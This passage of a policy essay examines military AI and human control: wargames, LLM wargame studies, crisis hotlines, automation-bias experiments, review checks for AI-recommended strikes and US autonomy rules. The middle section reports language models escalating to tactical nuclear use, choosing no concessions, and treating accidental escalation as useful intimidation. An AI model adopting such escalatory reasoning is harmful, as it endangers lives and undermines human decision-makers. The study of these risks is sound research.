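Because there are so few historical cases, researchers also use wargames. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND had people play out a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, has published an account of the moves.

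The United States and Japan held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic. China only watched. On the advice of its AI, it then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in the blockade, which failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations. It sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

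RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The account of the moves suggests that other causes mattered at least as much. The American side misread a blockade that an AI had designed, and China treated unmanned ships and aircraft as low-risk targets, but attacking them drew in a crewed submarine. Blockades and submarine campaigns usually last for days, which leaves time to ask what the other side intends. The missile defences were among the fastest systems in the game, and switching them to automatic did not cause escalation.

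The American and Japanese side mostly had people making decisions and machines at the front, while China relied more on machines for decisions and had more people at the front. RAND judged the first arrangement less likely to escalate, because people can reconsider and losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate than losing people. But it also left China with the initiative, which supports the fear that human control will be too great a military disadvantage.

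Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to signal resolve. An opponent may back down from a machine that nobody can call off in time, but this threat depends on giving up the ability to stop. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. RAND called the study exploratory. A single game can show a plausible route to war but not how likely it is, and the players had to imagine weapons that neither country had yet deployed widely.

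### Wargames between language models

Researchers can run a game many times if language models play it. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had models act as the leaders of eight invented countries and choose from 27 kinds of action over 14 simulated days. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some runs they used nuclear weapons, according to a policy brief on the study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback.

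*Human vs. Machine* (2024) is a better test because it compares models with people. Lamparth and colleagues had 107 national security experts play out a crisis between the United States and China, then ran the same game with language models in place of the experts. The people and the models agreed on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate the players' discussion or only state the team's decision. The simulated players barely engaged with each other, and the models could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and preferences.

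Those models are now old. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two changes requiring little expertise showed promise in limiting escalation in a similar 14-day game. The study used one small model without safety training, so newer models may respond differently.

The largest recent study bears more directly on time. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time and chose from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score that the models did not see. Nuclear threats began at 125, tactical nuclear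 use at 450 and threats of strategic nuclear attack at 850, and all-out nuclear war scored 1,000.

Nine games had no explicit deadline. In the other twelve, the scenario set a time limit, and the side that was behind when it expired would lose. GPT-5.2 and Claude had very different results under the two conditions:

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
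| GPT-5.2's median peak escalation | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2's games with tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a deadline, and its opponents took advantage. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply, sometimes on the last turn, against opponents that had come to predict restraint. In one deadline game, its written reasoning included a warning that time pressure could bias it "toward worst-case interpretations".

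A deadline in these games meant that defeat became final on a certain turn, not that the models had less time to think. They wrote about 780,000 words, or nearly 1,200 per player per turn, and escalated anyway. The experiment supports the idea that an approaching deadline makes a player more willing to gamble, but it doesn't test whether a slower decision would be more careful. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so these may explain part of the difference.

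The models rarely backed down. None chose any of the eight options that involved concessions. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the simulation randomly made GPT-5.2's move more violent than intended. Payne had built in such accidents and told only the side whose move was changed. Sometimes a model reasoned that its own accident was useful because it made the model look dangerous, which suggests that a channel for explaining accidents helps only if the players want to use it.

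The models used tactical nuclear weapons at alarming rates: Claude in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Press reports often give the rate as 95%, but Payne's paper gives that figure for games in which both sides made nuclear threats, and King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also applies it to threats.

These rates may depend on the rules of the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. Their models set their own goals and could describe any move instead of picking from a list. The countries avoided war, and did so again when one of them had new tactical nuclear weapons. When that country was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear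 weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their set-up differed from Payne's in two ways at once, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

Another explanation, from Panda and Reddie's *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), is that models escalate because their training texts contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about how crises end peacefully. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one unchanging model, varying the goals and the list of moves separately. This experiment would be inexpensive, and until somebody runs it, nobody should treat a percentage from one of these games as a fixed property of a model.

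### What such games say about governments

Real leaders deal with colleagues who disagree, generals who may object to an order, and allies who call them, and they may die in the war they start. A language model playing a head of state faces none of this. Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at Princeton University, suggests models may not understand "stakes" as people do. Even human players know that nobody will die in a game, and League and Dawson think wargames in general push players to act more than real life does.

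More runs don't remove this problem. A thousand games with one model give a precise picture of that model, including any biases from its training, but they are not equivalent to observing a thousand independent governments. Researchers also have little to check the results against, because no two countries have ever fought a nuclear war. League and Dawson found that when a model played France in their Napoleonic games, it invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation, which suggests that it was repeating history rather than responding to the game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a study of whether prompts in another language can strengthen restraint, points out that Payne ran every game in English.

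The games are more informative about the advice that a model might give. Zhao, quoted by Jacobs, says planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when they have very little time. If they do, a model that becomes more aggressive under a deadline would be most dangerous when leaders had the least time to question its advice. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that open-ended wargames should be used for now to test such models. In his view, no game that uses a language model should influence doctrine or crisis plans without a safety case, a documented argument that others can audit. One of his concerns is "decision laundering", in which a staff that already wants to attack cites the game as if it were independent evidence.

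### When speed prevents a larger war

A fast defence can give leaders more time to decide how to respond. In April 2024, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of them, and President Biden urged Israel's prime minister to treat that as a victory. Israel responded five days later with a small strike. If the attack had killed hundreds of people, the government would have been under far more pressure to retaliate heavily at once. That October, about 180 Iranian ballistic missiles did more damage, and Israel hit back harder. But Iran's ally Hezbollah had been weakened by then, among other changes, so we can't tell from these two cases how much the defence contributed to Israel's restraint in April.

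Speed and Iran's advance warning of its missile attack on Al Udeid in June 2025 both helped. President Trump thanked Iran for the notice and announced a ceasefire the same day.

Quick strikes on launchers could also keep a war small by stopping attacks that other countries would feel obliged to answer. In 1991, the United States hunted Iraq's Scud launchers and sent Patriot batteries to Israel largely to keep Israel out of the war. The hunt may not have destroyed any launchers, and experts still disagree about how many Scuds Patriot stopped. Israel stayed out anyway, perhaps because the visible effort mattered more than the results.

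A strong defence against nuclear missiles can instead encourage a first strike. A country that can stop the few enemy missiles left after its first strike has more to gain from attacking, which lowers the threshold for attack in Schelling's problem. Partly for that reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit such defences.

Supporters of speed also argue that hesitation invites attack. GPT-5.2's defeats in the games without deadlines fit this argument, but its opponents exploited its restraint, not its slowness. Deterrence usually requires adversaries to be certain that a response will come. Argentina's leaders invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 partly because they did not expect Britain to fight for them, and Britain retook the islands even though its fleet took weeks to arrive.

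### Whether a rival's speed forces the issue

Ross Coffman's warning that American rivals mean to take people out of such decisions leads to an argument from competition. If the opponent lets machines decide, and the faster side wins, a force that keeps a human in the loop will lose. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* gives some support to the first premise. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) It reports Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, as saying that China's military wants to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. But a commander who gets better analysis sooner can still make the decision, so faster decisions needn't be automatic.

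The premise hardly matters for missile defence. A navy would need automatic fire even if every rival kept a human in the loop, because a fast missile reaches the ship in about half a minute whether a person or a program ordered its launch. Whether a rival automates its decisions matters more against a swarm that can change its plan mid-raid, because the defenders then have to respond to its changes of plan as well as its speed.

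For a strategic strike, deciding faster often gains little. Suppose AI cuts a decision from six hours to six minutes, but the bombers still need ten hours to prepare and reach the target. The bombs then arrive after about ten hours instead of sixteen, but a fixed headquarters will be there either way.

Sometimes the gain is real, and a country has to compare it with the added risk. Let $g$ be what a country gains, and its rival loses, if only that country lets software launch strategic strikes. Let $q$ be the chance that its software starts a war by mistake, and $L$ the loss to each country from that war. The table gives the country's expected result:

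| | Rival keeps people deciding | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people deciding | $0$ | $-g - qL$ |
| Automate | $g - qL$ | $-2qL$ |

In both columns, automating improves the result only if $g$ is greater than $qL$. If $g$ is 5, $q$ is 1% and $L$ is 1,000, automating gains 5 and adds an expected loss of 10, so the country should keep people deciding even if its rival doesn't. If $L$ is only 200, the added loss is 2, so both countries have a reason to automate, and each ends up with $-4$ instead of 0. In this second case, the competition argument is right, but an agreement to keep people deciding would leave both countries better off.

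Nobody has measured $q$, and $g$ depends mainly on how much a surprise attack could destroy. A country can reduce that potential damage, as Egypt did after 1967 by building concrete shelters for its aircraft, which made another attack like Israel's much less rewarding. A government that relies on an agreement instead can't easily check whether its rival is complying, because a single order, invisible from outside, may be enough to remove human approval.

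### Protecting time between governments

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. It carried text instead of voice, which gave each side time to translate and consider each message. On 8 June 1967, after Israel attacked the American ship USS Liberty during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving US carriers were going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

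A direct line works only if somebody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is developing CATALINK, a crisis communications system meant to be more resilient. In *Before the first AI crisis*, three of the institute's specialists, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

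Advance notice can also save time. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Such notice would have helped the officers who had to interpret the Soviet submarine launches of March 1980.

The United States and China made their first joint statement on AI and nuclear weapons in November 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said something similar. Governments give up little by making these promises, since none has said it wants to let software decide. The promises also don't cover the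 software that ranks warnings and options before a leader sees them.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks between their governments on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they added plans for a channel to report AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither measure has any enforcement or verification, and treats both as ways to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding rather than as arms control. The channel may deal mostly with civilian accidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to cover incidents such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. One says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

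The military commitment broadened, at least by the American account, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's Xinhua news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

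Bessent's wording would not restrict automatic missile defence, because shooting down a missile is not a major operation. But it would also do little to restrict planned strikes. Centrum.cz asks in a Czech news report, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, whether a person would have to confirm each attack or could simply approve the whole operation. If approving the operation is enough, the opening attack on Iran, including the strike on the school in Minab, would have complied.

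Some proposals would build in a physical delay, for example by storing warheads apart from their missiles so that nobody can launch within minutes, however urgent a warning looks. China long kept most of its warheads this way, but the Pentagon expects it to hold many of them at higher readiness by 2030, according to Asia Financial. Critics point out that two countries might race to put their warheads back during a crisis, and that the first to finish would be tempted to attack before the other was ready. The danger is smaller if both have some weapons that would survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines at sea.

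A military version of the stock exchange's five-second pause would be harder to arrange. Two governments could agree to hold fire, except against incoming weapons, for an hour after any clash between their unmanned forces. Each would have to trust the other not to use the hour to prepare a larger attack, and both would need a reliable way to tell that a clash had begun.

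## Designing checks that make people judge

An hour's pause helps two governments only if somebody uses it to find out what happened. Similarly, a review before a strike is useless if the reviewer clicks "approve" on everything. Talbert calls such a reviewer "structurally present but functionally absent". He thinks "The AI already checked that" is one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

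Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to rely on it, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. A good check would lead people to reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting many more right ones, which is harder than making them suspicious of everything.

### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still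 in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much. But changing an answer was often right, because some of the advice was correct. Participants had also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right when choosing between two answers, so many were close to guessing and had little reason to prefer their own judgment.

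Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. They estimated that, in easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. Military training may explain the difference, but the researchers couldn't show that it does. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, although its advice was no more likely to be right. A tool's good record may therefore make trained people less careful with it.

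Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, but this probably overstates their aversion. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with advice. The researchers count 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

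Serving soldiers may trust AI less than they trust people. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky says in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns against drawing too much from a single study.

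A third group of military participants mostly ignored the AI. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian trainee officers watch short films of a stranger near friendly soldiers and decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those an AI system would add, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the wrong labels made a detectable difference to the officers' decisions. The full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), limits this finding to simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. It may not apply to targeting staff, who usually can't tell by looking whether a building is a barracks.

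These results suggest that soldiers don't automatically defer to software. Reports of hasty approval in real campaigns could still be right, because the participants knew that researchers would study their choices and had no long queue of targets to clear. Kahn and colleagues add that their test could detect errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. If officials are right that the staff who approved the school in Minab as a target expected Maven to flag old intelligence, they made an error of omission.

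### Making people think first

The best-known test of deliberate friction is *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed pictures of meals to 199 people recruited online and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others got one of three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that interrupt quick, habitual thinking. They had to either make their own choice before seeing the AI's, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

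| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the rate of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Over all the questions, the forcing designs made no significant difference. By a rough calculation from these averages, people using the designs were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. So the designs seem to have made people reject some good advice too. That might be worthwhile for a planned strike, where a wrongful attack usually does far more harm than a delayed one.

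The three designs did about equally well, though the study was probably too small to rank them. When the advice was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a force that chooses software by its users' preferences may choose badly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, also warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

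The numbers from meals may not carry over directly to targets. Professionals may do better than people recruited online, although *AI Knows Best?* (2025) suggests that expertise gives only partial protection. When an AI wrongly labelled teaching examples, tutors still gave wrong answers 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. The simulated AI was also wrong about a quarter of the meals, while a targeting system may be wrong far less often, and rare errors are harder to catch. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reported that people searching images for objects missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

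### Eight checks

Talbert proposes five of the checks below, and a sixth as a fallback. Four of the eight have had at least an indirect test.

| Check | Talbert proposes it? | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the finder from the approver | Yes | None found |
| Hide the confidence score at first | Yes | Hiding the whole recommendation, with civilians |
| Make challenging as easy as accepting | Yes | None found |
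| Require a one-sentence reason | Yes | None found |
| Show rival hypotheses | Yes | Mixed results with intelligence analysts |
| Require a second person | As a fallback | No benefit in simulated flights |
| Set a minimum review time | No | A 30-second wait, with civilians |
| Cap approvals per reviewer | No | None found |

Somebody who has spent hours finding a target has a reason to want it to be real. Separating the finder from the approver leaves the decision to someone who hasn't put in those hours. Talbert notes that US practice for urgent targets already mostly works this way. Separating the roles takes extra staff and time for the handover, so he would let small units use a short mental break or a check by another person instead. Separation fails if the finder hands over a conclusion without the evidence, or if software found the target and both people read only the software's summary.

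Talbert would also hide the software's confidence score until an analyst has recorded a first judgment, so that a figure like "94%" doesn't anchor that judgment. Buçinca and colleagues tested a stronger design, which hid the whole recommendation. An analyst who sees a bright box around one building already knows what the software has recommended. In the same experiment, telling people when the AI was unsure made no significant difference, which gives some reason to think the score matters less than the recommendation. Recording a first judgment takes a few minutes, and analysts can defeat the check by typing anything that unlocks the next screen.

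The third check concerns the layout of the software. Talbert argues that approval becomes the default if a reviewer needs five clicks to question a target and one to approve it. He wants both to be equally easy and the underlying evidence to be quick to open. This takes designers some effort but adds almost no time for reviewers. The Israeli experiments suggest that more detail will make people more willing to accept the software's targets, which is good only if the detail helps them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Making it as easy to click "challenge" as "approve" also achieves little if a challenge leads to a form and an angry phone call. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum creates the same imbalance for equipment requests.

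Before authorising a strike, the decision-maker would also have to write one sentence explaining why this target meets the criteria now. If they can't, the authorisation pauses. The sentence would need to give a reason that a colleague can check and an investigator can read later, such as "Two images from this week show workers carrying drone wings into the building", rather than just "Meets criteria". Writing this takes about a minute. It becomes useless if people paste the same text each time or let the software draft it, so a force could require every reason to include a source and its date.

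Showing rival hypotheses is the check that most directly addresses the triage trap, because it restores options that the software would otherwise filter out. Intelligence analysts have long used a similar method on paper, listing several explanations and scoring each piece of evidence against all of them. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested it on 50 analysts in 2019. They found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias and some signs that it made judgments less consistent. Software might score the evidence more consistently, but it could also fail to generate the true explanation, or fill the list with implausible rivals that make its top-ranked explanation look better.

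Adding a second person is the most familiar safeguard, but it can double the work. In 2000, Linda Skitka and her colleagues reported that two-person crews in simulated flights followed wrong automated instructions as often as people working alone. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two American Rangers were wounded. Ramos doesn't explain why everyone was wrong, but men who had heard that the enemy was closing in may have been quick to see enemies. A second reviewer should therefore work from a separate source, without being told what to expect.

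A minimum review time stops a reviewer from approving a target until, say, 15 minutes have passed. Nobody can finish early, so there is no reward for rushing. But reviewers might open ten files at once and let the clocks run, so they need something to do in that time, such as writing the first judgment or comparing the rivals. The minimum also needs an override, with a recorded reason, for when a target is about to escape.

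The time a proper review takes sets a cap on approvals. At 20 minutes per target, one person can review 24 in an eight-hour shift. The Maven user who could reportedly approve 80 an hour would reach that cap in 18 minutes.

Shereshevsky gives another reason to limit the number of targets. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. He argues that AI weakens this restraint, with the example that people might identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system 50 a day. The argument is theoretical, and he offers no measurements. A cap would restore some of the restraint by making commanders choose the targets that matter most. Staffs could evade it by counting ten buildings as one target or by adding untrained reviewers.

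### One target, with and without the checks

Suppose software recommends striking a warehouse that it identifies, with 94% confidence, as a store for drone parts. The software bases this on an informer's report, night-time lorry traffic and a militia member's phone signal. But the militia left in the spring, and an aid agency now keeps flour there. The numbers in this example are invented.

Without the checks, the reviewer reads the summary, sees the score and approves the target in two minutes. The commander sees the reviewer's approval and takes another minute. Nobody has opened the informer's report, which is seven months old.

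With the checks, a reviewer who had no part in finding the target first looks at unlabelled images and writes "warehouse, purpose unclear". The software then shows its recommendation, and the reviewer has to explain why it differs from what they wrote. They can open the informer's report and see its date with one click. The software also lists other explanations, including food storage, which would also account for the lorries. When the reviewer tries to justify attacking now, the best reason they can give is based on information from last spring. A second person, who checks a list of aid sites instead of the same file, finds the agency's name.

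Several checks would have caught this mistake, so the last ones added nothing in this case, but they are useful for errors that the earlier checks miss. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 files are wrong and that the quick reviewer catches none of them. For each check, the last column counts only the errors that the checks above it missed.

| Check | Minutes added | What it could catch | Wrong files caught |
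|---|---|---|---|
| Separate approver | 2 | A finder's wishful reading | 1 |
| First judgment before the recommendation | 3 | Images that don't fit the label | 3 |
| Sources one click away | 1 | Old intelligence | 4 |
| Rival hypotheses | 4 | Evidence with a harmless explanation | 2 |
| One-sentence reason | 1 | A case based on the past | 1 |
| Second person with another source | 6 | Wrong building, or a new occupant | 3 |
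| 15-minute minimum for the file | 0 | Nothing by itself | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | | **14** |

For 1,000 targets, the checks reduce the number of wrong files from 20 to 6 but raise the time per target from 3 minutes to 20. The minimum review time adds nothing to this because an honest review already takes longer. The extra work is about 283 hours, or 20 hours for each wrongful strike prevented. A force that wanted to attack all 1,000 targets in a day would need about 36 more people working eight-hour shifts. If the second person only rereads the first person's file, the checks take the same effort but catch 11 errors instead of 14.

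Reviewers will also reject some good targets. If they wrongly set aside 3% of the 980 correct files, about 29 real military sites would not be attacked that day. The staff can look at buildings again the next day, but missing a missile launcher could be serious. For launchers, they might keep only the quickest checks, such as opening the sources, which catches four errors in one minute.

### Substitutes when there are only seconds

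Most of these checks take minutes, so they may be impractical in a defence that lasts seconds, as Talbert accepts. When defence is automatic, people have to make their judgments before or after the raid.

Testing can show how often a system fires wrongly, but proving that the rate is low takes many tests. If a system makes no wrongful shots in $n$ independent tests, the tests rule out only rates above about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. To show that it fires wrongly at fewer than one friendly aircraft in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 realistic encounters without a mistake. They can run that many only in simulation, which leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of.

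Narrow firing rules compensate for some of this uncertainty by excluding objects the testers didn't cover. People also forget to update rules, as shown by the worldwide threat profile that led to the loss of the Tornado. A force could make its rules expire after 12 hours unless an officer checks them against the current flight plan and renews them. The officer would have minutes to make that judgment, which the crew won't have later. If nobody renewed the rules, the system should probably require human approval to fire rather than switch off, which could leave the crew defenceless.

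Rehearsal shows whether a crew can use its veto in time. Suppose a system fires five seconds after it classifies a track, but crews in exercises need eight seconds to recognise a friendly aircraft and press the stop button. The crew then cannot prevent the first shot. The force could lengthen the delay when the threat is low, or assume in its plans that crews can stop only later shots. A good abort control would let the crew stop fire in one sector, or destroy an interceptor in flight, without shutting down the whole defence.

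Afterwards, reviewers can examine the system's logs for near misses as well as accidents. If only a working identification reply kept the system from firing automatically on 40 friendly aircraft last month, the zones or profiles are too broad, even though nobody was hurt. Reviewers could also use the logs to count how often a person's veto saved a friendly aircraft, which they can't learn from accident inquiries.

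### Ritual and careers

The strongest practical objection is that people under pressure will complete the checks without thinking. In 2009, the surgeon Alex Haynes and his colleagues reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist. When the Canadian province of Ontario required such checklists, David Urbach and his colleagues studied 101 hospitals and found no significant fall in deaths, although the hospitals reported that nearly everyone used them. Careless use of the checklists is one possible explanation, but the two studies also differed in other ways. Even so, records of completed checks are poor evidence that people thought about what they were checking.

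Career incentives may affect reviewers' judgment more than software design does. Commanders can easily count targets struck and minutes saved, but they have almost no way to count the wrongful strikes that reviewers prevented. A reviewer who delays a good target may hear about it the same day, but may never learn of having approved a bad one. Talbert therefore argues that no interface can protect judgment if evaluations and promotions punish people for exercising it. In another experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer errors with automation when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance, which suggests that what a force rewards can change how carefully people check.

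Seeded test cases would give commanders a better measure of whether reviewers catch errors. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites a similar proposal for "reliance drills", exercises that test whether people notice when an AI is wrong. A targeting staff could put false files into the review queue, such as one that labels a clinic as a barracks, and record who catches them. Frequent test cases might also keep reviewers alert, because errors would no longer be so rare. The software would have to make it impossible for a seeded file to reach a weapon. The fakes would also have to look like real mistakes, or reviewers would learn to spot only the fakes.

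Scores based on few seeded errors are unreliable for judging individuals. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 seeded errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Commanders should pool results across a team before comparing workflows, and use individual results mainly for training.

Auditing rejection rates takes less work, since the records already exist. If one file in 50 is wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors, the chance that they reject none of 500 files is about 0.7%, so a reviewer with that record has probably stopped checking. But if only one file in 200 is wrong, the chance rises to 29%, and the same record would be weak evidence. If a reviewer's rejection rate is unusually low, someone should reread a sample of their approvals. A force should not set a quota of rejections, because reviewers would meet it by rejecting harmless cases.

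These remedies work only if commanders want to find the errors. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures might require personnel to trust software more than its accuracy justifies. They think the use of Lavender in Gaza reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted, and that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. If so, a reviewer could pass every seeded test and still approve strikes under a confidence threshold that allows too many mistakes. The officer who sets that threshold should have to record and sign for the expected number of wrongful strikes.

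## Rules that separate fast defence from slow attack, and cases that fit neither

A targeting staff can adopt most of those checks itself, but whether a weapon may choose its own targets is for governments to decide. The United States has had a written policy on this since 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Paragraph 1.2.d makes automatic defences easier to approve than other autonomous weapons, which resembles the part of Talbert's rule that allows fast defence.

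### Paragraph 1.2.d

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from its operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. Among other things, they check that it will operate only within the time and area its commander intends, and that its design accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target.

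Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon from this review: semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected; automatic defences of places or vehicles with people in them; automatic defences of uncrewed vehicles and vessels; and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers.

The exemption for defending people has the most conditions:

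| Condition | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-supervised | Weapons that nobody can stop | A gun that fires by itself while a sailor watches |
| Materiel targets | Weapons that pick out people | Firing at aircraft and boats with people aboard |
| Local defence | Probably a shield over a whole country | Launchers some distance from the site |
| Intercepting attempted attacks | Strikes on forces that have not attacked | Shooting down missiles and drones on their way |
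| Time-critical or saturation attacks | Arguably, a single slow drone | A fast missile, or many slow drones |
| Installations or platforms with personnel | An empty depot | A base, a warship, a tank |

The directive doesn't define "local" or "time-critical", but it does define supervision. Operators must be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A supervisor who has two seconds to veto each of 60 shots can hardly do that, and neither can a crew that needs eight seconds to react to a system that fires after five. If testers applied the definition strictly, some weapons that militaries call operator-supervised might not qualify.

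The 2012 version covered only weapons on the vehicle or at the installation they were defending. In 2023 the Pentagon added "networked" defence, in which the weapon may be somewhere else. This makes sense, because the launcher with the best shot at a missile may be on another ship. But the change also makes it harder to say what "local" excludes.

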